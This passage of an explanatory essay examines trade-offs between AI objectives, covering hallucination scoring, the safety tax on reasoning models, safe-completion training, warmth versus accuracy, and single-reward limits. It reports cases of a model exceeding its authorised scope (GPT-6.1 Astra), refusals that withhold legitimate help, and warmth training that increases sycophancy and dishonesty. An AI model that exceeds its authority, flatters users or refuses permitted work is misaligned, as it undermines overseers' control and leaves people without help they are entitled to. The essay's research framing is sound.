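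Abstaining when unsure prevents some wrong answers but also gives up some correct ones. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and is 95% sure of its answer to 60 of them and 50% sure of the rest. If its confidence is accurate and it answers everything, it gets 77 right and 23 wrong. If it answers only when it is more than 90% sure, it gets 57 right and 3 wrong, and leaves 40 blank. A test that only gives one point for each correct answer favours guessing, by 77 points to 57. If the test also deducts nine points for each wrong answer, guessing scores −130 and abstaining scores 30. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

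"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a correct answer earns one point and declining to answer earns zero, a penalty of nine points makes answering worthwhile only when the model is more than 90% sure. When the penalty is unstated, no single model is generally best under every penalty unless it is always right, because a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bold one under others. If the question states the penalty, the same model can be best under all of them by adjusting how often it answers. The model must still trade answering more questions against making fewer mistakes, but it no longer needs a fixed weighting between them.

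Greater capability alone does not remove the conflict between calibration and truth. Kalai and Vempala expect even an ideal superintelligent model to hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately. Search tools can supply some of the facts a model lacks, and the model can decline to answer when it still lacks the facts it needs.

### Valid text and complete coverage

A model can avoid errors by producing very little text, so a good model should also be able to produce a wide range of valid text. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) studied whether a model can do both. In their setting, a language is a set of valid strings, and the model receives a growing sample of strings from an unknown language on a known list. The model is consistent if it eventually produces only new, valid strings. It has breadth if it can eventually produce every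 valid string outside the sample. They proved that for most interesting lists of languages, no model in a broad class that includes today's language models can achieve both consistency and breadth.

Suppose the strings are whole numbers. The unknown language might contain every whole number, or only those from some floor upwards, where the floor is zero or a negative number. After many examples, the lowest so far is −7. The floor could be −7 or −1,000, or there could be no floor. If the model never goes below the lowest example, its lower limit will eventually match the floor if there is one, but it will always miss infinitely many numbers if there is none. If it treats every whole number as valid, it will produce invalid numbers whenever there is a floor. A model that produces only new positive numbers never makes a mistake, but it never covers the negative ones.

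The general proof starts by assuming that a model has both consistency and breadth. The strings it could produce would then eventually match the unknown language, apart from those it had already seen. An observer could identify the language by checking which strings the model could produce and comparing them with the languages on the list. But Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had already shown that, for many lists, nobody can identify the language from valid examples alone, so no such model can exist for those lists.

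The observer must be able to tell reliably whether the model could ever produce a given string, which is possible for any model that writes one token, or piece of text, at a time, as current language models do. Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju later found a list of languages for which no model of any kind can achieve both properties. Consistency alone is much easier. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, two of the researchers behind the fairness theorem, proved in 2024 that it is possible for every list of languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

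More computing power would not remove this conflict, since the proof allows the model any finite amount of computation for each token. Examples of invalid strings would remove it. If the model is told that −8 is invalid, it can infer that the floor is above −8. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that with both valid and invalid examples, a model can achieve consistency and breadth for every list that can be numbered in this way. They take this as a reason to train language models on human feedback about bad answers.

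Later work by Kleinberg and Fan Wei describes a method that, without such feedback, eventually makes no errors and still covers a substantial fraction of the language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every error rate there are lists of languages for which a model can reach that rate but no lower one. It extends the result to combinations of error rate and breadth, but it leaves open when a model can gain breadth by accepting more errors, so the general trade-off between the two is still unknown even in this simplified setting.

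### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proved that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once, as they define those terms. A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, although it may say "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. These definitions are much stricter than the everyday meanings, so the result does not show that no AI can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent in the ordinary sense.

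Their main proof adapts methods that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing used in the 1930s. Let A be an AI system that judges whether computer programs eventually stop. Someone writes a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A answers that G stops, G runs forever. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once.

If A answered that G stops, it would be wrong, so an accurate A never gives that answer, and G therefore stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can conclude this, but A cannot give it as an answer. This version assumes that A always reaches a verdict and doesn't choose it at random, but Panigrahy and Sharan also prove the result without those assumptions. They extend it to planning problems and to checking whether a program ever does something harmful.

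Accuracy in this sense is different from safety. A system could give only correct answers and still help someone build a weapon, while another could be safe to use despite misjudging one harmless program in a billion. Ordinary trust also requires less than this kind of accuracy, since patients can trust a doctor who occasionally makes mistakes. The proof that G stops depends on the assumption that A is accurate. A could even output the statement that G stops if A is accurate, as long as its official verdict was "don't know".

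The definition of human-level reasoning is also more demanding than the usual one, because a single unsolved problem is enough to fail it. People might fail a similar test, since a person could not correctly predict a program that did the opposite of whatever that person predicted. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not claiming human reasoning is superior in general, and they do not rule out a system that has all three properties in a looser sense.

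But some looser definitions do not help. In another version of the theorem, the system gives probabilities, which may be wrong by up to 25 percentage points. The system still always abstains on at least one program that provably stops at least 99% of the time.

Greater capability does not remove the conflict either. Developers could improve A until it gave the right answer about G, but someone could then write a new program that did the opposite of whatever the improved system predicted. The system may lose very little, though, because it could still solve a vast number of useful problems. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, somewhat speculatively, that programs that call on an AI system to judge them may become less far-fetched as AI systems become more general.

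### Averages over every possible problem

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimisation in 1997, state that all algorithms perform equally well on average across every possible problem of a given type, if each problem counts equally. This can seem to show that any AI's strength in one area must come with weakness in another. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often cite the theorems to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists.

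Suppose an algorithm is given a record of whether a machine worked on each of three days and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible four-day records. Each three-day record can be followed by either a working day or a breakdown, so every prediction rule is right in exactly 8 of the 16. Now suppose a machine that has worked for three days is three times as likely to work on the fourth as to break down. After three working days, a rule that predicts another is right 75% of the time, and one that predicts a breakdown is right 25% of the time.

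Counting every possible problem equally gives most of the weight to problems with no pattern. For example, fewer than one in a thousand sequences of 100 zeros and ones can be described using fewer than 90 zeros and ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the equal weighting "misguided" as a description of real situations. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a good deal of structure, and that neural networks, the type of program behind most current AI, are well suited to that structure.

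*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* proves that some algorithms do better than others on average if simpler problems get more weight, although it describes very general algorithms that no computer could run exactly in a finite time. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* points out that it is circular to expect patterns to continue because they have continued before. But this old philosophical problem affects everyone who learns from experience, and it does not show that getting better at one real task makes an AI worse at another.

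If an algorithm does better on every problem people face and worse on patternless problems that never arise, people lose nothing they need. There may still be trade-offs between real tasks. An average over all possible tasks cannot show whether an AI that gets better at diagnosis must get worse at scheduling operations, because that depends on those two tasks and how the AI learns them.

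## What current systems show about trade-offs as capability grows

Researchers can check whether two real aims conflict by training an AI system towards one and measuring the effect on the other. A better system can move the frontier outward without ending the trade-off, as the hospital's imagined plan scoring 8 and 7 would. The trade-off disappears only if one plan is at least as good as every other on both aims, like the ideal plan scoring 9 and 9.

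Some trade-offs are inherent in the task. No answer can be both very short and very detailed, and exact instructions for breaking into a network help both security testers and criminals. Other trade-offs come from the training method. For example, teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests can make it worse at mathematics, even though solving an equation doesn't require answering dangerous requests.

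Changing the method helps to tell these causes apart. If the loss disappears, the original method caused it. If the loss remains, the cause could be the task or a flaw shared by every method tried so far. Measuring a loss in current systems therefore does not prove that it is unavoidable.

### A safety cost that depends on the training data

OpenAI had already found in 2022 that training its InstructGPT models on human feedback lowered their scores on some standard language tests, and that mixing in some of the original pretraining greatly reduced these drops.

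The trade-off can be much larger for reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. In one set of examples, a short fixed thought came before each refusal. In the other, called SafeChain, the refusals followed long chains of reasoning. The table shows the model's average score on three mathematics and science tests, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

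| Version of the model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and short refusals | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |

No version beats another on both measures. Reasoning training raised the reasoning score by 23 points but more than tripled the harmful answers. Safety training then removed many of the harmful answers but lowered the reasoning score by 31 points with the short refusals and by 7 with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety second.

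Results from two other models make the trade-off look less like a general rule. After SafeChain training, LIMO32B lost 8 points on a science test, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek lost only 1 point from the same training, although its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so Huang and colleagues suspected that training reduces capability less when the examples resemble what the model would write itself.

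*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on a smaller model, s1.1-7B. The model rewrote the safety examples in its own words and was then trained on the rewritten versions. Its average reasoning score fell from 57.8 to 48.7, compared with a fall to 18.5 when it was trained on the original short refusals. The share of safe responses rose from 38.3% to 96.3% with the rewritten examples and to 99.5% with the originals. Rewriting therefore prevented about 30 of the 39 points of reasoning loss and gave up about 3 points of safety.

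Rewriting another set of safety examples, called R1-ACT, doubled the model's reasoning score from 21.1 to 42.3 and left its average safety on three tests at 98.4%. This clearly improved the trade-off between reasoning and safety, but the model was less safe than that average suggests. On a fourth test, it gave harmful answers about 40% of the time with either the original or the rewritten examples.

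Most of the loss in these experiments came from the method, but some remained. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also found that earlier remedies left a slight loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) presents a newer method meant to improve safety without reducing general capability.

There is also reason to doubt that refusing harmful questions must make a model worse at mathematics. A developer could put a separate program in front of the model to block harmful questions and pass on the rest. This would take some extra computing but leave the model itself unchanged, so it would answer mathematics questions as well as before, except for any harmless ones that the program blocked by mistake.

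### Answers between complying and refusing

Requests that could serve either a good or a bad purpose are harder, because the conflict lies partly in the task. OpenAI used to train its models either to comply with such a request or to refuse it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the company replaced this choice with training that judges the answer instead of the request. The training reward is:

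reward = helpfulness × safety

Helpfulness and safety are each scored from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer to a doubtful request would score 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while a flat refusal would score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Each would earn a reward of 0.1. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, earning a reward of 0.6. The new training favours this kind of answer, which a model that can only comply or refuse cannot give.

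Yuan and colleagues compared an old and a new model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers judged both models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, some of them harmless. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old model's, and the new model gave a third fewer answers that they considered clearly unsafe. Reviewers also found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one more helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties.

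OpenAI was testing its own method, and an automatic grader found a small drop in safety on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Still, the reviewers' ratings suggest that the new training made better combinations of safety and helpfulness possible, though it did not remove the trade-off. Safe alternatives and well-explained refusals earn credit on the helpfulness score, but a chemist with a good reason to want the withheld details still doesn't get them.

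The same pattern appeared when reviewers compared GPT-5, which had the new training, with the older o3. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe and 85% of o3's, and preferred GPT-5 for helpfulness by 56% to 32%. Yuan and colleagues think the method suits stronger models especially well. But GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of greater capability from that of the new training.

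### Warmth and accuracy

Aims that seem unrelated, such as warmth and accuracy, can also conflict. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) collected 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbots' replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten conversations.

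All five models became less accurate. On questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the chance of a wrong answer rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm models and the originals grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.4-point average for plain questions. The problem mostly didn't show up on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, where only the smallest model scored much lower on either.

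Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, to check whether any retraining would have made them less reliable. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. This suggests that warmth caused the drop in reliability, although warm and cold replies may differ in other ways too. The title of the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, is more definite than the published title, which has "can" in place of "makes". Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm would make it less reliable.

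Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, trained three models on a larger set of similar conversations, once with the chatbots' original replies and once with warm versions. Training on the original replies often hurt performance as much as training on the warm ones. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, fell from 74% to 65% on a test of common misconceptions with either version. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between the long, casual conversations and the short factual questions in the tests.

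They then built a smaller training set from material that resembled the tests. Warm training on this set didn't change the misconceptions score for two models and lowered it by 2 points for the third. But on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, warm training lowered honesty in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. They used only 125 MASK questions, so the 9-point fall is about 11 answers. Models trained to be warm only where the subject called for it scored 15, 29 and 7 points higher on MASK than the uniformly warm ones.

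These experiments suggest that much of the lost accuracy came from the training data, while some of the lost honesty came from making the model warm in every situation. Ibrahim and colleagues mention skilled therapists as a source of examples that are both warm and honest. Such therapists show that people can often be both, even if a model that imitates ordinary kindness also learns to tell white lies.

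### Aims that need no dial

Developers could save some trouble if they knew in advance which aims conflict. In September 2026, Tsoi and Dönmez asked in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* when a single model can improve on two objectives together and when someone has to choose a balance. They paired helpfulness with seven other qualities and trained a separate model at each of several weights. At a weight of 0.8, for example, helpfulness counts for 80% and the other quality for 20%.

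Before this training, they also measured the conflict rate between two objectives and the correlation between their scores. Two objectives conflict on a pair of answers if, for example, raters find one answer more helpful and the other more concise. The conflict rate is the share of pairs on which this happens. The correlation, measured across a starting model's own answers, is close to 1 if the two scores rise and fall together and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Objectives with a low conflict rate and a high correlation should be easy to improve together.

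| Quality paired with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both clearly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.98 | 3% | 5 of 5 |
| Coherence | 0.91 | 7% | 5 of 5 |
| Complexity | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| Length | −0.16 | 23% | 1 of 6 |
| Concision | 0.16 | 77% | 0 of 6 |
| Honesty | 0.85 | 18% | 0 of 5 |
| Instruction-following | 0.88 | 16% | 0 of 5 |
| Truthfulness | 0.81 | 19% | 0 of 5 |

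Length and concision are opposite goals for the same quality. The training scores came from human raters for the first five rows and from GPT-4 for the last three. A separate scoring model then judged the trained models' answers to 400 new prompts.

For correctness, training moved the frontier outward and also reduced it to a single model. Of the five models, the one with 90% of its weight on correctness scored highest on both correctness (0.706, up from 0.636 for the starting model) and helpfulness (0.702, up from 0.621), so there was no trade-off left to choose. The same happened with coherence. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that a dial for such pairs would offer users a false choice.

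This is direct evidence that some pairs of aims do not conflict, but these are easy cases, since correct answers are usually more helpful than incorrect ones. A correlation of 0.98 also suggests that the scoring model barely distinguishes the two qualities, in which case raising one score almost automatically raises the other.

Concision, by contrast, conflicted with helpfulness. The two models with at least 80% of their weight on concision gave shorter and less helpful answers than the starting model, and the two with at least 80% on helpfulness gave longer and more helpful ones. This conflict seems to come from the task itself, since a longer answer has room for more of what a reader might need.

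The last three rows were surprising because every model got worse on the second objective, despite high correlations and moderate conflict rates. Many of the models had started to repeat themselves, and some wrote answers averaging about 970 words, compared with 234 for the starting model. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new answers from the same models with a setting that discourages repetition, honesty and instruction-following improved along with helpfulness at every weight. The apparent conflict had therefore come at least partly from how the models generated text. Tsoi and Dönmez could not tell whether the new answers were better or scored higher only because the scoring model penalized repetition.

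Truthfulness still fell, from 0.595 to between 0.543 and 0.574, while helpfulness rose from 0.442 to about 0.55. The two measurements taken beforehand were nearly the same for truthfulness and honesty, so they could not have predicted the difference. That difference could come from a real conflict, like the one between warmth and accuracy, or from a quirk of the scoring model.

In a second experiment, Tsoi and Dönmez paired helpfulness with harmlessness. Across six models with evenly spaced weights, each increase in the weight on helpfulness made the answers more helpful and more harmful. This is a frontier of the kind that Byrnes describes, and a developer would need a way to choose a point on it. Setting the weight was not an entirely reliable way to do so. A model trained separately at a weight of 0.7 was less helpful and more harmful than the one trained at 0.6, so part of its shortfall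 came from an imperfect training run.

Tsoi and Dönmez also tried to reach settings between those they had trained, without training another model. They tested using the model with the nearest weight and blending the parameters of the two models on either side. Blending came closer overall, but neither method reliably matched a model trained for the chosen balance.

All of these models were small and several years old, and Tsoi and Dönmez trained each one only once. The results support testing each pair of aims separately, but they don't show which conflicts would remain in a much more capable system.

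### What greater capability changes

Larger models do not consistently have smaller trade-offs. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to be warmer, all five became less accurate, including GPT-4o. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports a test of 13 open models, each told to play agreeable and disagreeable characters. Playing agreeable characters made Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B much more likely to flatter users' opinions, but had less effect on a smaller model, Granite 3.3 2B, and a larger one, GPT-OSS 20B. Differences in training may affect the trade-off more than size does.

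A restriction can also take away more useful abilities as a model becomes more capable. A rule against advanced hacking takes nothing away from a model that cannot hack. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after classifying it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk. According to OpenAI's announcement, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the full cyber capabilities.

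This is a clear example of a safety-capability dial, with one setting for the public and another for approved testers. The public setting withholds something the model can do, so security staff outside the approved group lose a tool they could have used well. Some of this loss may be avoidable, because much of the difficulty is that OpenAI cannot easily tell a defender from an attacker. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the similar example of a cybersecurity expert who asks for code to analyse vulnerabilities, and suggests that a model should ask whether the person has authorisation. A reliable way to check the answer would let OpenAI help more defenders without helping more attackers. Some conflict would remain, because an authorised person can still misuse the code or lose control of it.

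Later in September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI gave up an early release for safety, which is a cost to the project in Leike's sense. Byrnes worries that developers will choose the less safe setting. OpenAI did not do so here, but a single decision is weak evidence about what its competitors would do.

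The decision does not show that a model has to exceed its authority to be capable. Most customers want an agent that stays within its instructions, so a model that ignores them is also doing its job badly. If further training fixes the fault and leaves the model's other abilities intact, the fix will have required only a delay and extra work. If the training also makes the model give up too early on difficult tasks, OpenAI would have to try other methods to find out whether that loss of performance was necessary.

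## Whether one number can express every trade-off

A company that gives up an early release to avoid a risk, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, could still be pursuing a single objective that weighs the release against the risk. This is the main reply to the argument from trade-offs. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask whether a single number can capture such trade-offs, for example when an autonomous taxi must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Decision theorists have worked out exactly what conditions preferences must meet for a single number to capture them.

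### From preferences to a score

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about when a single score can represent an agent's preferences. It covers lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. The preferences must satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
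- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a chance p of A, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of B, with C otherwise. The reverse also holds.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

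Suppose the hospital's managers think B is the best of the four plans in section 1 and D is the worst, and give them utilities of 1 and 0. To find the utility of A or C, they ask what chance of getting B rather than D would be exactly as good as getting that plan for certain. If the answer is 60% for A and 90% for C, their utilities are 0.6 and 0.9. The managers can now compare lotteries they have never thought about. A coin flip between A and B has an expected utility of 0.8, so they should prefer C.

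Continuity guarantees that each of these questions has an answer. Independence lets the managers replace A in the coin flip with the lottery they consider equally good, so the coin flip becomes an 80% chance of B and a 20% chance of D. C is better than the coin flip because it is as good as a 90% chance of B, and a higher chance of the best plan is better.

The managers never had to put weights on usefulness and safety. They traded one against the other when they compared whole plans, and the utilities reflect those comparisons. The comparisons could still be wrong, since expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out. But the managers can want both usefulness and safety, be unable to have the most of each, and still satisfy all four axioms.

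### What weighted sums miss

Some objections to using one number are really objections to weighted sums. Suppose the hospital had only these three plans:

| Plan | Usefulness | Safety | Equal weights | 3:1 for usefulness | 3:1 for safety | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| G | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

Plans E, F and G are all on the Pareto frontier, but G never has the highest weighted sum when both weights are positive. If the weights are w for usefulness and v for safety, E scores 10w, F scores 10v and G scores 4w + 4v. E and F average 5w + 5v, so at least one of them must beat G. G wins if the hospital instead ranks each plan by the lower of its two scores, or by their product, which is 16 for G and 0 for E and F.

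Using E on half of all days and F on the rest would average 5 on both aims. If only the long-run averages matter, that mixture is better than G, and a weighted sum correctly ranks G below it. But a day with no safety may be a disaster that a safe but useless day cannot make up for. In that case the hospital should score each day separately and then average the scores, which gives 4 for G and 0 for the mixture. This procedure satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

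Averaging first and then taking the lower average would give the mixture 5, but it would break independence, because a coin flip between E and F would be better than either even though the two would be equally good.

Bao and colleagues call it a "scalar fallacy" to assume that values add up linearly and can compensate for one another. They worry that a high score for helpfulness could offset a severe safety violation. This is a good objection to a weighted sum, but other single scores avoid the problem. OpenAI's reward for safe completions, described in section 4, multiplies helpfulness by safety, so an answer that scores 0 for safety gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is.

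### Strict priority

Bao and colleagues recommend putting some aims strictly ahead of others. Under this rule, called lexicographic ordering, the hospital would always choose the safer plan and consider usefulness only when plans are equally safe. Words in a dictionary are in this kind of order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

A single number can do this with the hospital's whole-number scores. Multiplying safety by 11 and adding usefulness gives 31, 73, 102 and 60 for plans A to D. This ranks them in order of safety, because one point of safety is then worth more than the whole range of usefulness from 0 to 10.

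If safety can vary continuously, no weight on it is large enough to ensure that it always comes first, because two plans can differ in safety by an arbitrarily small amount. A more complicated formula would not help, because no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering. Vamplew and colleagues cite this result, and the standard proof goes back to the economist Gerard Debreu in 1954.

Suppose safety and usefulness can each take any value from 0 to 10, and some function u gives higher numbers to better options. At each level of safety, an option with usefulness 10 is better than one with usefulness 0, so u gives it a higher number. The gap between these two numbers always contains a fraction.

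At any higher level of safety, both options are better than both of these, so their gap lies entirely above this one and contains a different fraction. Every level of safety would therefore have its own fraction. But all the fractions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, while any such list of the values from 0 to 10 leaves some out. This means there are more levels of safety than fractions, so u cannot exist.

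Giving safety strict priority over usefulness violates continuity. If A and B are equally safe, A is more useful than B, and C is less safe than both, then any chance of C, however small, makes a mixture of A and C worse than B. With no chance of C, the mixture is just A, which is better than B, so no mixture is exactly as good as B. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1953 that several numbers, compared in order, can represent preferences that satisfy the other axioms. An agent with strict priorities can therefore still have a best option, even though no single number represents its whole ranking.

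This limit is real, but it may not matter much in practice. If instruments measure safety only to the nearest thousandth, a weight of 10,001 on safety is enough to give it strict priority. A hospital that gave safety true strict priority would give up any amount of usefulness to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. Usefulness would hardly ever affect its decisions, because two plans are rarely exactly equal in safety.

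People who say that safety comes first may want only a limit on risk. Suppose the hospital wants the most useful plan with at most a 5% chance of serious failure. The first plan has usefulness 10 and a risk of 8%, and the second has usefulness 6 and a risk of 4%, so the hospital chooses the second. Now suppose that a coin flip will decide whether the hospital uses its chosen plan or a harmless one with usefulness 2. Choosing the first plan then gives an average usefulness of 6 and a risk of 4%, while choosing the second gives 4 and 2%. Both are within the limit, so the hospital switches to the first plan.

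The harmless plan was equally likely either way, so this reversal breaks independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can also break continuity. The hospital could avoid the reversal by replacing the limit with a large penalty for each failure. That would arguably be closer to its aim, since a limit on probability is usually a means of preventing failures.

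### Rewards that arrive one step at a time

Machine learning researchers have a related dispute about whether a single reward is enough. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives as it acts. Silver and his co-authors, discussed in section 1, wrote that a single reward can also represent trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods that use several rewards as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single reward is the special case, since a method that can handle any number of rewards can handle one.

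Vamplew and colleagues also point out that an agent that tracks several rewards can adapt quickly when priorities change, and can explain which aim it gave up for another. A plan's total of 13 could come from scores of 7 and 6 or from scores of 4 and 9, so people who see only the total cannot recalculate it with new weights. This is a good reason to keep the separate scores, but it doesn't show that one number cannot rank the options.

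The biological argument against a single score has a similar weakness. Some brain regions may compare different drives on a common scale, but the relative values change with circumstances, as when food becomes more valuable to a hungry animal. A single score can account for this if it depends on how hungry the animal is.

A more serious limit comes from the Markovian rewards that reinforcement learning usually uses, which depend only on the agent's current situation and action. The agent's total for a whole history is the sum of these rewards, usually with later ones discounted. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markovian reward can express certain tasks, including always moving in the same direction on a grid.

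In a smaller version of that task, a hospital robot passes two junctions. It may turn left at both or right at both, but not left at one and right at the other. The second junction looks the same to the robot whichever way it turned at the first. The robot earns L₁ for turning left or R₁ for turning right at the first junction, and L₂ or R₂ at the second. The two acceptable routes therefore earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, while the two unacceptable routes earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the acceptable routes cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

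The difficulty arises because a Markovian reward ignores the past. Scoring the whole route with a single number would avoid it, because each acceptable route could score 1 and the others 0. Engineers could also let the robot remember its first turn and reward it for repeating that turn.

Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small simulated environments and found, in nearly every setting they tried, some that no Markovian reward could express. They also devised an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment or shows that none exists.

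Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a Markovian reward can express. If preferences over histories satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, there is always a reward that matches them, namely the increase in utility that each new experience brings. But calculating that increase may require remembering the entire past. A Markovian reward is possible only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, which amounts to requiring that

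u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here t is an experience, h is whatever happens afterwards, r(t) is the reward for t, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. An experience can add a fixed amount to the total and shrink the differences between possible futures, but it cannot reverse their ranking. The robot's task requires a reversal, because turning left at the second junction is better if the robot has already turned left and worse if it has turned right.

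*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a similar result for agents with several rewards. A single Markovian reward can reproduce a ranking of the agent's possible behaviours only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of its rewards. Except in trivial cases, this excludes strict priority, thresholds, and ranking by the lowest of several totals. When behaviours are ranked by the lowest total, the best next action may depend on which reward the agent has received least of so far.

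Their results also contradict the claim that Markovian rewards can represent attitudes to risk. Suppose an agent prefers a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 points or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. A utility equal to the square root of the points would explain this, since the certain 5 has a utility of about 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. But if the agent earns 5 points twice, the first 5 add 2.24 to its utility and the second 5 add only 0.93. The same event would have to earn different rewards depending on what came before, which Markovian rewards don't allow. Giving the agent a record of its points so far would solve this, as Bowling and colleagues note for a similar case.

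Some instructions concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate give the example of requiring an agent to always be able to return to its starting point. For a robot in one particular building, engineers could write a suitable reward by listing every place the robot could not get back from. That list would be wrong for a building with different one-way doors, and Skalse and Abate proved that no ordinary reward expresses such a task in every environment. An objective that works in one place may therefore need rewriting for another.

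These proofs require the reward to rank every possible behaviour correctly. A Markovian reward can always make one particular behaviour optimal, as long as that behaviour is a fixed rule for what to do in each situation. Skalse and Abate use the stricter test because training rarely finds the best behaviour, so the ranking of the others matters too. A perfect objective, as section 1 defines it, only needs to have its maximum in the right place. But if its other scores were wrong, it would be a poor guide for any system that fell short of the maximum.

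### Whether capable agents must maximise something

A stronger claim is that any sufficiently capable AI will in effect have a single objective, because an agent without one can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap that for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. It is then three pence poorer, and the cycle can repeat. According to the argument, a capable AI would avoid such losses, so it would satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and behave as if it maximised expected utility.

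*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) rejects this argument, whose first premise is that breaking any of the four axioms exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss. Philosophers have given such arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, although some dispute the one for completeness. Nobody has given one for continuity. The closest attempt shows that an agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and would still pay the full penny if the risk were 0.1% or far smaller. That may seem foolish, but the agent gets a lower risk in return, so the loss is not guaranteed.

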